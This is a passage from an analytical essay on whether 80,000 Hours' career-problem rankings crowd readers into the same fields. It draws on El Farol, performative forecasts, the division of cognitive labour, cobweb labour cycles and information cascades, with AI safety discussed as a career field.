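The coordination advice also accounts for small fields. 80,000 Hours describes each person as surrounded by rings of communities, with less coordination in the outer rings. Someone entering AI safety can treat the outermost ring as fixed while paying close attention to what others in the field are doing. The staff think most people should work on the top problems while these are far short of their ideal share, and expect the value of joining different problems to even out only later. They judged that effective altruism as a whole had probably not reached that later stage, but a single problem or employer could fill up much sooner.

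Defenders can add that a field's capacity grows as early entrants start to mentor later ones. Neel Nanda was a maths undergraduate expecting to go into finance or do a master's degree when 80,000 Hours introduced him to AI safety researchers, which helped him find several internships. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and now leads a team there that studies how AI systems work internally. 80,000 Hours says he has helped turn this work into a thriving field by mentoring many less experienced researchers. But newcomers take years to become mentors, and until then others who arrive at the same time need supervision from the few people who were there before them.

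## The view that a ranking defeats itself when many people follow it

Someone who reads a ranking alone can treat everyone else's choices as fixed. Several hundred people who read it in the same few months cannot, because each of them is changing the field that the others are about to join. This leads to an objection that would apply even if 80,000 Hours had put every problem in the right order. It has four premises:

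1. Each further person who joins a problem adds less than the one before.
2. Many readers see the same order, and most of those who act on it aim for the top.
3. They choose before anyone has revised the list to allow for their choices.
4. They are numerous compared with the people already working on the top problem.

If all four premises are true, the top problem can become a poor choice for many who choose it. The ranking is then self-defeating, because advice that is correct for one reader becomes wrong when many readers act on it. This could happen even if most of the world ignores the list, since the fourth premise concerns only the people already working on the top problem.

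### Three problems and 500 readers

An invented example with three problems, called Large, Middle and Small, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Returns are logarithmic, so the good done on each problem is its weight multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of people working on it.

| Problem | Weight | People already working on it | Good done by the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
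| Middle | 30 | 30 | about 1 |
| Small | 10 | 20 | about 0.5 |

A ranking by marginal value puts Middle first, Small second and Large last. Once 30 people have joined Middle, its workforce has doubled to 60, and the next person to join adds 0.5 units, the same as on Small. From then on, Small should be first. After 470 people have joined Middle, it is no better than Large.

Suppose 500 people read the list on the same day and all join Middle. The last to join adds about 0.057 units, roughly a ninth of what they could have added by joining Small. The table compares the total gain when everyone joins Middle with the gains from other ways of choosing, for audiences of 500 and 5,000.

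| What the readers do | Gain from 500 readers | Gain from 5,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
| All join Large, the biggest field | 24 | 108 |
| All join Middle, the top of the ranking | 86 | 154 |
| Spread evenly across the three | 88 | 224 |
| Follow the best possible split | 98 | 235 |

The best split of 500 readers is about 382 in Middle, 118 in Small and nobody in Large. The ranking sends everyone to Middle, which becomes badly crowded, but these readers still do more than three times as much good as they would by joining the biggest field. Evidence that advice has crowded people into one field is therefore not enough to show that they would have done more good without it.

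The loss grows with the audience, though. With 500 readers, following the ranking does about seven-eighths as much good as the best split would. With 5,000, it does about two-thirds as much, because most of the 5,000 should join Large. With about 31,000, it would do no more good than joining the biggest field.

Spreading readers evenly across the three problems does slightly better than following the ranking when there are 500 readers, and much better when there are 5,000. This would count against the ranking if readers could find the three problems without help. But if they had to choose from ten problems, seven of them worthless, spreading 500 readers evenly across all ten would gain only about 45 units. Much of the value of the advice in this example comes from picking out a few good problems, which an unordered short list would also do.

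Revising the ranking also helps a great deal. If the 500 readers arrive in five groups of 100, and the staff revise the ranking after each group, 400 readers end up on Middle and 100 on Small. They gain 97.8 units, almost as much as under the best split. Five groups of 1,000 would gain about 232 of a possible 235. The staff would need to know where each group had gone before the next one chose, which is difficult when people take years to train.

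So far, we have assumed that anyone who wants to work on a problem can. In practice, employers limit entry. If Middle has only 50 vacancies for 500 applicants, it stays uncrowded, but 450 readers have spent months applying for jobs they didn't get. The total gain is about 29 units if they all go back to ordinary careers, and about 61 if they all find work on Small. These figures leave out the benefit to employers of a better choice of candidates. But the result depends mostly on where the rejected applicants go, and a reader who has prepared only for the top problem may find it hard to work on the next one.

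### The El Farol bar

The best split determines how many people should go to each problem, but not which people. If 500 readers are equally suited to every problem and all read the same page, any argument that persuades one of them to choose Small would persuade all of them. The economist W. Brian Arthur used El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, to describe the same difficulty.

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) sets out a version in which any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. Each week, a hundred people decide whether to go to a bar, which is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many people came in previous weeks. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, they all stay at home and it is empty.

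Arthur simulated people who used different forecasts. He gave each one a random selection from several dozen simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "67". Every week, each person acted on whichever of their rules had been the most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. About 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60% forecast fewer, although individuals kept switching between rules. Arthur's explanation is that errors correct themselves. If 70% of people expected more than 60 people for a while, only 30 would turn up, and rules that forecast about 30 would start to look accurate.

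This works only if people have enough different rules. Arthur points out that if every rule forecast fewer than 60, all hundred people would turn up every week. If everyone had the same set of rules, a case Arthur leaves to the reader, they would all follow the same rule each week, so attendance would be either 0 or 100. A ranking that everyone reads has a similar effect. The belief that AI safety is neglected could also work like a rule that always forecasts fewer than 60, if people keep repeating it as the field fills.

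Identical people can solve this problem by choosing at random. In Arthur's problem, if each person randomly forecasts a crowd with a probability of 40% and a quiet night with a probability of 60%, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Economists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Similarly, each of the 500 readers could draw a card from a full pack and join Small if it is a spade and Middle otherwise. About 125 would go to Small and 375 to Middle, for a gain of about 98 units, almost exactly the best possible. The EA Forum's reference entry on *Altruistic coordination* warns that the communication and trust needed for good coordination can be hard to maintain. Drawing cards requires neither, but few people would be willing to choose a career at random.

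Differences in fit help spread readers out even without cards, since a biologist and a lawyer may choose different problems from the same list. But readers who weigh their fit using today's values will still choose Small too rarely. The next person currently does twice as much good on Middle as on Small, so by those values a reader should choose Small only if they would be more than twice as good at it as at Middle. If one reader in twenty meets that condition, only 25 of the 500 will choose Small, which is far too few. Under the best split, the two problems are equally valuable to join, so anyone even slightly better at Small should go there. Fit spreads readers out even less if most of them are programmers or otherwise have similar skills.

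Arthur's bar-goers also have an advantage over people choosing careers, because they learn each week whether they chose well and can choose differently the next. Someone entering a field may take a year or more to discover that it is crowded, and by then they have turned down other work. But overcrowding at the bar spoils the evening for everyone, while in the three-problem example even the last person to join Middle does some good.

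### Predictions that change their own outcome

What an adviser publishes about readers' choices may change those choices. A published forecast can still be accurate when people react to it, as two papers showed in 1954. Herbert Simon's was about election polls that influence voters, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), was about a market in which suppliers respond to a published price forecast. According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that such reactions made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible.

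The two papers share a piece of reasoning that Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains with a single equation. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

R(P) = P

Such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome. For a single quantity, R can be drawn as an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. This line must meet the diagonal that runs from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, and the forecast equals the outcome where they meet. For several quantities, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

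Suppose 80,000 Hours publishes a forecast of how many of its 500 readers will join Middle. If it forecasts zero, 450 join, and one fewer joins for every two people added to the forecast. Then 400 readers would join after a forecast of 100, and 250 after a forecast of 400. After a forecast of 300, exactly 300 would join. So 80,000 Hours can publish an accurate forecast even though the forecast affects what readers choose.

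To find that number, the adviser has to know how readers will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera calls this a stringent requirement, and a forecaster might never discover the right figure even though it exists. In the model of trade under uncertainty in Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

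Perdomo is more optimistic about finding the right forecast. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how people will react, and can learn by publishing predictions, observing the results and adjusting. Halving the error takes four times as many observations. This could work well for a school that makes predictions about thousands of pupils, but it would be much slower for a ranking that stays the same for months.

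How people react also depends on what they want. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Palacio-Vera finds that a correct public prediction is possible when a group includes enough hermits and people learn from their mistakes, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. When everyone is a tracker, a forecast can come true because people fully believe it.

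Someone entering AI safety may be both a hermit and a tracker. They may look for a neglected problem, as a hermit would, but also want colleagues, a mentor and an employer with secure funding, which are easier to find where others have gone. If 80,000 Hours announced that many people were about to start working on digital minds, some readers would become less interested and others more so. The announcement would defeat itself only if it deterred more people than it attracted.

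Even an accurate forecast may not lead to a good result. In the example above, the forecast of 300 is accurate, but the best split would send more than 380 people to Middle. In an extreme case from Perdomo, an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or below, and one point less likely if it is above 50%, so no single forecast is accurate. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more will be right on average, but will give people no idea whether the event will happen. Forecasting 0% or 100% would be wrong by only one point and would make the outcome almost certain.

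A ranking raises a further difficulty because it can change people's choices abruptly. If the staff move Small from second place to first, everyone who simply follows the top entry switches at once, so R is no longer continuous. In the three-problem example, with 500 such readers, no order remains right after they have acted on it:

- With Middle first, the value of the next person there falls to 0.057, below both Small and Large.
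- With Small first, the value of the next person there falls to 0.019, and Small becomes the worst of the three.
- With Large first, the value of the next person there falls to 0.04, and Large remains the worst.

Whichever problem the staff put first ends up last. In his example, Perdomo avoids the jump by randomising the prediction. A website could do the same by showing Middle first to about three-quarters of visitors and Small first to the rest. Some readers would reasonably object that a random order is not anyone's opinion of which problem is most pressing, so the staff would have to explain what they were doing.

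Publishing numbers would be simpler. If the page gave targets of about 380 more people for Middle and 120 for Small, and readers split that way, the two problems would end up about equally valuable to join and the advice would still be correct.

### Dividing researchers between approaches

The same question arises within a single problem. Technical AI safety researchers can choose from several approaches and can't be sure which will work, so they may want to pursue more than one even if they agree on which is most promising. Philosophers of science have studied this as the division of cognitive labour.

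Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can examine X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that each of them has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they are "still working on the problem". Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the group would have done better if some of them had built models.

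To work out how many, Kitcher gives each method a ceiling p, which is its chance of success with unlimited staff, and a number c for how quickly it responds to extra people. With n people, its chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−cn))

If N researchers choose between two methods with ceilings p₁ and p₂, and only one method can succeed, the best number for the first method is

(cN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2c

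Suppose there are 100 researchers, c is 0.05, and the ceilings are 60% for X-rays and 30% for models. If everyone uses X-rays, the chance of success is about 60%. Splitting them by the formula, with 57 on X-rays and 43 on models, raises the chance to about 83%. The 57th person on X-rays adds very little because the method is already close to its ceiling.

Kitcher then imagines a second group of chemists who only want to win a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so crowding makes a method less attractive, even one that is more likely to work. With the same figures, 72 of these chemists end up using X-rays and 28 using models, and the chance of success is about 81%. This is almost as good as the best division and far better than the high-minded chemists' result.

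Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that science already has an incentive of this kind. The priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens explains the rule as a way to divide researchers between programmes for society's benefit, and finds that it suits cases where a second success adds little to the first.

Many people entering AI safety resemble Kitcher's high-minded chemists. They want the problem solved and don't much mind who solves it, so if they all ask which approach is most promising, they may all choose the same one. A researcher who wants to make a name has a reason to look for a less crowded approach. But selflessness doesn't have to lead to crowding. Kitcher also considers people who care about the group's success and will pursue an approach they consider inferior if that helps. They would divide themselves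 well among the approaches if they knew how many others were working on each.

Incentives can also fail to prevent overcrowding. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several ways in which one research programme could end up with far more people than is optimal. For example, if researchers are biased towards a certain kind of programme, the smaller rewards in a crowded one deter some of them from joining, but not enough to cancel the bias.

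The premise that each further person adds less may not hold in a very small field. The first few people may achieve almost nothing because they have nobody to check their work, share equipment or cover the parts they can't do. Kitcher represents this with another curve, an S-shaped one that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. If a method reaches its ceiling with 60 people, the first adds about 0.08% of what the method can achieve and the thirtieth adds about 2.5%, thirty times as much.

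On this curve, when everyone in a large community uses the same method, someone who tries another alone achieves very little, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is for several people to move together, as happens when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the graduate students along. A ranking could likewise send thirty people into a field such as digital minds in one year. For fields that small, following the same ranking may work better than thirty people each judging separately. But the curve flattens as the method approaches its ceiling of 60 people, and an audience of 500 would far exceed that.

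All these models assume that people know what others are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this assumption by simulating 500 scientists who chose between an easier project and a harder one. The projects were equally valuable and had the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needed more people to reach that chance. The scientists were placed at random on a surface where distance represented how easily they could communicate. Each chose the project where they would add most to the chance of success, given the choices of everyone within a certain radius.

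When the scientists could see the whole community, most chose the harder project, as they should in a community that large. When they could see only 12 units away, half the distance needed to see everyone, most chose the easier one. Below 7 units, nobody chose the harder project. A scientist who can see only a few colleagues acts as if the community were small, and in a small community everyone should take the easier project. The exact distances depend on how densely the scientists are packed, but Muldoon and Weisberg found the same kind of shift under many settings.

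An entrant such as Ruth is in much the same position. She knows what her friends and the people on her course are planning, but not what several hundred strangers decided after reading the same page. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science, not just individual choices, can help a community reach a good division of labour. 80,000 Hours could be one of these institutions. Its advisers could publish how many of the people they speak to intend to work on each problem, so that readers could take this into account before choosing.

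## The view that entrants respond to shortages too late

People keep responding to a shortage after enough others have set out to fill it, because those still in training don't yet count as workers. Suppose someone reads this year that AI safety is short of researchers and starts a doctorate. By the time they finish, people who read the same thing one or two years earlier will already be looking for work. Because of this delay, even a reader who knows where everyone else is heading can arrive at the wrong time. Crowding can also happen without delay, if five hundred readers all choose the same problem on one day.

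Economists have studied this in other occupations as the cobweb cycle, in which shortages and surpluses alternate. They first described it in farming, where growers decide what to plant long before the harvest. It is named after the shape it traces on a supply-and-demand diagram.

### The cobweb model

The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* describes what happens after a sudden rise in demand for engineers, such as the one caused by the founding of NASA in 1958. New engineers need four years of training, so at first employers can only bid against each other for existing ones, and salaries jump. The high salaries persuade more students to enrol. Four years later they graduate together and outnumber the jobs available at that salary, so salaries fall. Fewer students then enrol, and four years later employers are short of engineers again.

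Two equations are enough to produce the cycle:

salary = 100 − number of workers

number of workers = d × last period's salary

The workers are the newly trained people looking for jobs, a period is the time it takes to train them, and d measures how strongly students respond to pay. The table shows two cases, one with a d of 0.8 and a starting salary of 80, the other with a d of 1.2 and a starting salary of 50.

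| Period | Workers (d = 0.8) | Salary (d = 0.8) | Workers (d = 1.2) | Salary (d = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 64 | 36 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 29 | 71 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | 57 | 43 | 62.4 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 34 | 66 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 52 | 48 | 65.9 | 34.1 |

In the first case, the swings shrink and the salary settles at about 56. In the second, they grow, even though the salary starts less than five units from the level at which it would remain constant. By the thirteenth period the formula gives a negative salary, so something outside the model would have to stop the swings before then.

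The salary stays constant if it starts at 100 ÷ (1 + d). Otherwise, it alternates between being above and below this level, and its distance from the level is multiplied by d each period. The swings therefore die out if d is less than 1 and widen if d is more than 1. If each extra worker lowers the salary by b units instead of one, the swings die out when b × d is less than 1.

A stable market can still take a long time to settle. If d is 0.8, the swings take eleven periods to shrink to less than a tenth of their original size. That is 44 years if training takes four years, but less than three years if it takes three months.

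### What students expect

80,000 Hours explained the cobweb model step by step in *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015), following a textbook by the Harvard economist George Borjas. The organization considered it reasonable to assume that training takes time, but more questionable to assume that students choose a career based on current pay. It also reported Borjas's view that there is strong evidence of cobwebs in many professions. 80,000 Hours advised readers to look up past pay, adjust it for inflation and take an average.

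This would steady the market as well as help the individual. If everyone in the unstable example responded to the average of the last two salaries, then after two periods at 50 the salary would go to 40, 46, 48, 43, 45 and 47, and settle at about 45. The swings die out as long as slightly more than one student in six uses the average, even if the rest look only at the latest salary. So this advice, unlike a ranking that sends everyone to the same problem, still works when many people follow it.

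A long-run average of vacancies is harder to apply to a new field. In AI safety, a ten-year average would include years when hardly anyone worked in the field, and might make a lasting shortage look temporary.

### Engineers

The best-known test of the model is by the labour economist Richard Freeman. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, used American data from 1948 to 1972. Peter Syverson later repeated the analysis and extended it into the 1980s. As Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, sets them out, the two basic equations are:

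first-year enrolment = a₁ × engineers' starting salary − a₂ × pay in other professions + a₃ × last year's enrolment

starting salary = −c₀ × new graduates + c₁ × research and development spending + c₂ × output of durable goods

Together the equations imply that a large graduating class lowers starting salaries, which reduces enrolment and leads to a smaller class four years later. Syverson's results for 1948 to 1972 agreed almost completely with Freeman's. In the salary equation, research and development spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation.

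In a later review, *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, Freeman (1982) gave a rough rule that a 1% rise in a field's pay increases the number of people training for it by less than 1% in the short run and by 3–4% if the rise lasts. He described the fluctuations in engineering as "stable and dampened", meaning that they shrink over time, and only a considerable shock would make supply greatly overshoot. The engineering market therefore meets the simple model's condition for stability.

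Enrolments still swung widely. By Syverson's figures, first-year engineering enrolment was 30,100 in 1950, 78,757 in 1957, 64,707 in 1962, 79,872 in 1965, 51,925 in 1973 and 115,303 in 1982. In the simplest cobweb model, a four-year degree produces an eight-year cycle, but the peaks here are eight and then seventeen years apart, and the low points twelve and then eleven. Outside events seem to explain this uneven pattern better than a self-sustaining cycle does. One of them was probably a change in federal spending, since the government paid for about half of all research and development and cut its spending in the mid-1960s and early 1970s.

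Syverson also notes that a surplus need not follow a shortage. If demand grows enough each year to absorb the extra graduates, there is no glut to deter the next class.

In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) concluded that students look ahead when choosing engineering, contrary to the assumption that they consider only the present. For example, when many people are already studying engineering, fewer new students choose it because they expect to compete with them for jobs. An earlier version of their model, described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, has equations for employers' demand, new entrants, the stock of engineers from year to year, and the career prospects that entrants expect. Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about those expectations, including that students go by current wages alone, as in a cobweb model.

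If all the students in the first example could foresee the result of their choices, about 44 of them would train instead of 64. The salary would fall from 80 to about 56 and stay there. Real students cannot foresee that much, but Ryoo and Rosen found that a model in which they look ahead to some extent fits the data reasonably well. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, which applies the same framework to Canadian scientists and engineers, also supports this model.

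Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidise training ahead of demand unless they have better information about the future than the people in the market. An adviser who announces a shortage should arguably meet the same standard. 80,000 Hours may well meet it for current hiring, since it talks to employers whom most readers never meet, but it is much harder to know how many people employers will want in four years.

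The data often can't show whether people choosing an occupation are short-sighted or forward-looking. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* reports that a cobweb model of occupational choice fits almost as well as one with forward-looking students, although the two behave very differently in simulations. Cycles in the number of new workers don't prove short-sightedness either, because in *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* they can occur even though everyone forecasts rationally and can change occupation freely.

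### Vets and petroleum engineers

Vets are a good test case because nearly all of them have to take the same long training. Smith, Seaman and Adamov (2021), in *Human Capital Investments Among Veterinarians*, analysed about thirty years of American data, using sales of pet food to represent demand for vets. Their estimates of what a 10% increase in each factor does to first-year enrolment at veterinary schools are:

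- Vets' starting salaries: up 5.4%, three years later
- Pet food shipments: up about 2%, three years later
- Number of veterinary graduates: down 1.4%, three years later
- Starting salaries for chemistry graduates: down 2.1%, in the same year

The third figure is characteristic of a cobweb, since a large class deters later students, and the full delay between choosing the career and graduating is about seven years. That figure is also statistically the weakest of the four. The second figure suggests that students consider more than salaries, which supports Ryoo and Rosen's model. Smith and colleagues conclude that the truth probably lies between the two models and warn that their results are sensitive to how they specify the equations. The response to salaries is modest in any case. With an elasticity of 0.54, the swings in a simple cobweb would grow only if salaries fell by almost 2% or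 more for every 1% increase in new vets.

Petroleum engineering shows what delay can do without any such feedback. According to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018), rising oil prices and a wave of retirements pushed up salaries, and American universities quadrupled their output of petroleum graduates between 2003 and 2013. The oil price crashed in 2014. Undergraduate enrolment was 11,474 that autumn, 11,069 a year later, 8,712 in 2016 and 6,263 in 2017, according to the industry magazine JPT. Graduations peaked at more than 2,300 in 2017, three years after the jobs began to disappear. By 2022, the expected total had fallen to about 400, according to World Oil's *ESG focus leads to dwindling numbers of new petroleum engineers*.

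The graduates hadn't caused the crash, so this is not a pure example of the cobweb model. Students had responded sensibly to the market but could not respond again until they finished their degrees. Some of the later fall may also reflect doubts about the future of fossil fuels.

### Published forecasts

If cycles come from poor information, better forecasts ought to reduce them. Neugart and Tuinstra make the theoretical case in *Endogenous fluctuations in the demand for education*. In their model, information about future returns is costly, so students use cheap rules based on the past, and these rules can destabilise the market. Neugart and Schömann (2002) infer in *Employment Outlooks*, an essay on several decades of forecasting in rich countries, that cheaper information might remove such cycles, other things being equal. But they think actual forecasts "very likely will not eliminate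 cycles", though they can reduce the cost of adjusting if they cover broad groups of occupations and nobody treats them as exact predictions.

This view rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. Neugart and Schömann knew of no study of whether employment offices send people to more suitable training when they receive forecasts. The National Academies add that forecasts would be most useful for predicting when demand will turn, but that turning points appear in the data only years later.

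Forecasts could also make a cycle worse. A forecast that merely repeats today's shortage to a larger audience effectively raises d, and in the simple model an increase from 0.8 to 1.2 turns shrinking swings into growing ones. Forecasts based on what employers say are also likely to be too high. Neugart and Schömann note that employers may exaggerate their needs to influence policy, as they suspect happened when Germany was deciding how many work permits to issue to IT specialists. Even honest employers may overestimate their needs, because each may plan to gain market share from the others and they cannot all succeed.

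*The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018) describes fears of an engineer shortage in the United States that lasted for decades after the Second World War and peaked in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Economists who looked at wages, employment and graduations found little evidence of a shortage. Students don't always respond to such alarms, however. By Syverson's figures, first-year engineering enrolments fell by 11% the year after Sputnik.

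### A published shortage in AI safety

People often enter AI safety because they are told the field needs them, not because it pays well. Syverson interprets Freeman's results similarly, suggesting that students respond more to vacancies than to salaries. But salaries fall as people enter a field, while a published claim of a shortage stays up until someone changes it.

Suppose the field is 100 people short, and the number of people who start training each year equals the latest published shortage. Training takes two years, nobody leaves, and the publisher doesn't subtract people already in training. The table shows the shortage each year, depending on how many posts funders add. Negative numbers are surpluses.

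| New posts | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 50 a year | 100 | 150 | 100 | 0 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 a year | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 a year, none after year 2 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 | −200 | −200 | −200 |

With no new posts, readers respond to the same shortage twice, because in year 1 nobody has arrived yet and the page still lists a shortage of 100 people. There would be no surplus if the listed shortage excluded places that people in training will fill, or if training took less than a year. With 100 new posts a year there is never a surplus, as Syverson's point about growing demand implies. But if funding stops growing, 200 people end up without posts, all of whom started training when the field was short of staff.

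Whether this happens depends on how well the assumptions fit. The assumption about delay is the easiest to check. The main programmes are short enough for an experienced software engineer to move into the field within about a year, so any overshoot should be small and brief for people like Ruth. It could be much larger for roles that need a doctorate, and larger still for research leads, who need years of experience after the doctorate. The page also adds to the delay if it relies on last year's conversations with employers.

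The last row of the table is a more serious worry than the first, because so many posts depend on Coefficient Giving's grants that one change in its plans could affect much of the field at once. Funders can also create demand for trainees without creating lasting jobs. The National Academies describe this happening in science, where research grants pay for graduate students whether or not anyone will need them after their doctorates. Many then take temporary postdoctoral posts, which delay their search for a permanent job and provide a reserve of trained people if demand picks up. A series of fellowships could likewise keep people in temporary posts in AI safety, which would hide a surplus for a while.

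The number of senior supervisors also limits demand for newcomers. If each supervisor can look after four newcomers and the field is 50 supervisors short, it has room for 200 fewer newcomers than it would with enough supervisors. An announcement that AI safety is "talent-constrained" will then attract mostly people who cannot fill the supervisor roles. The field can have too few senior staff and too many junior staff at the same time, for years, without any cycle.

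The analogy is weakest in the second half of the cycle, when a surplus puts people off. Students who wanted a good salary will leave a field that stops paying one, but someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may apply however many others do, and apply again the next year. In that case the surplus would persist and no new shortage would follow. But many of those who give up can go back to well-paid work in software, so the surplus may shrink unnoticed.

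Selective programmes also limit how far the number of trained people can overshoot. When places are fixed, a surge in interest leads to more rejections immediately rather than unemployed researchers several years later, so it doesn't produce the delayed oversupply seen in a cobweb cycle.

### Evidence of a true cycle

A programme can be very selective in a field going through a cobweb cycle, or in one that is growing steadily and has always been hard to enter. Distinguishing the two would require yearly figures for applications, training places, people finishing, vacancies and the time taken to fill them. The figures would have to separate junior from senior roles and engineers from policy specialists, because a shortage in one group can offset a surplus in another. They would also have to include people who leave the field or never get in.

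In a true cycle, a large group of newly trained people would make posts harder to find, applications would then fall, and vacancies would become hard to fill again about one training period later. The pattern would repeat roughly every two to three training periods. If the field were instead growing steadily with stiff competition, applications and posts would both keep rising, and a large intake one year would not reduce interest the next. The dates of funding decisions would also need checking, because if jobs become scarce just after a large foundation cuts its grants, with no unusually large intake beforehand, the cause is more like the oil crash than a cobweb cycle.

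The dates when advisers announced shortages and when they withdrew those claims also matter. 80,000 Hours' past appeals for operations staff and researchers are an obvious source. A rise in applications after an appeal would show only that people responded, whereas a cobweb also requires that they arrive after the need has passed.

For roles that take many years to train for, the record is still too short to test this view. Smith and colleagues had about thirty years of data on vets and could not choose between the models, and AI safety has been a sizeable field for much less time. Short fellowships could already have gone through several cycles, and their organisers should have most of the figures needed to check.

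## The view that one dominant adviser spreads the same mistakes to everyone

If an adviser ranks a problem much higher than its importance warrants, people who trust the ranking can end up working on the wrong problem even when there is room for all of them. This worry differs from crowding, which mainly affects those who join late, because the mistake affects early and late entrants equally. Adjusting the ranking for how many people already work on each problem doesn't correct it.

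Suppose 500 readers each follow an adviser who has a 20% chance of being wrong. If they all use the same adviser, there is an 80% chance that nobody is misled and a 20% chance that everybody is. If fifty of them go to each of ten advisers, who make their mistakes independently, 100 readers are still misled on average, but there is about a 97% chance that no more than 200 are. Having several advisers therefore makes it very unlikely that the whole field is wrong at once, even though the average reader is no better informed. It also means that some people will be working elsewhere and might notice the mistake.

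### Information cascades

A group can also settle on the same mistake without any adviser, because its members watch one another. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, modelled people who choose in turn after seeing earlier choices, and found that they copy others instead of using their own information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently reached a similar result in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice is to follow the people ahead, regardless of their own information.

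Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol choose in turn between problems A and B. Each has private evidence, such as a talk with a researcher, that points to the better problem 70% of the time. Each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

1. Ann's evidence favours A, so she chooses A.
2. Bob can work out what Ann's evidence was. If his also favours A, he chooses A. If his favours B, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin, which in this case comes up A.
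3. Carol sees two people on A. She knows that Ann's evidence favoured A and that Bob's probably did, so A is the better bet even if her own evidence favours B.

Carol would have chosen A either way, so her choice gives the fourth person no new information. The fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position as Carol, so a hundred people may choose A because of one conversation and one coin toss.

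If each person's evidence is right with probability p, the chance that a long line of people settles on the better problem is

p(p + 1) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

If p is 70%, a group settles on the better problem about 75% of the time, so watching everyone else's choices raises accuracy by only five points. If the people in a group of a hundred could also see each other's evidence, they would almost certainly find the better problem.

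Cascades break easily. Everyone in one can work out how little evidence it rests on, so a little public news may change their minds. The order in which people choose also matters. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that if the first person is known to be even slightly better informed, everyone else follows at once. They add that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which stopped junior judges from simply deferring to senior ones.

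People who trust the same public source can make the same choice without watching each other. Ann, Bob and Carol could read the same problem ranking on different evenings, never meet, and all choose A. Unlike people in a cascade, they can read and check the reasons for the choice, and a correction to the page can reach all of them. But they may also be harder to persuade. They believe, often rightly, that the ranking is based on a lot of research, so one conversation that favors another option is unlikely to change their minds.

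In the review's example, if a public source is right 72% of the time, everyone follows it and ignores their own evidence. Ann and Bob are slightly better off, but Carol and everyone after her would have been right more often without the source. A source that is right 90% of the time leaves everyone better off. So a public source does harm in this model only when it is barely more accurate than its readers.

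### Ten advisers and one source

Entrants often check a ranking by asking other people. Suppose ten people each get such questions right 70% of the time, and all ten choose the same one of two equally likely answers. If they chose separately, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If they all took the answer from one article that is also right 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3. Independent advisers will sometimes disagree, but the majority of ten will still be right about 90% of the time if a coin settles ties, compared with 70% for ten people repeating one article.

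Most advisers are somewhere in between, with some evidence of their own and some that they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. In the simplest case, n advisers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Together they are worth this many independent advisers:

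n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Ten advisers are worth | A hundred advisers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
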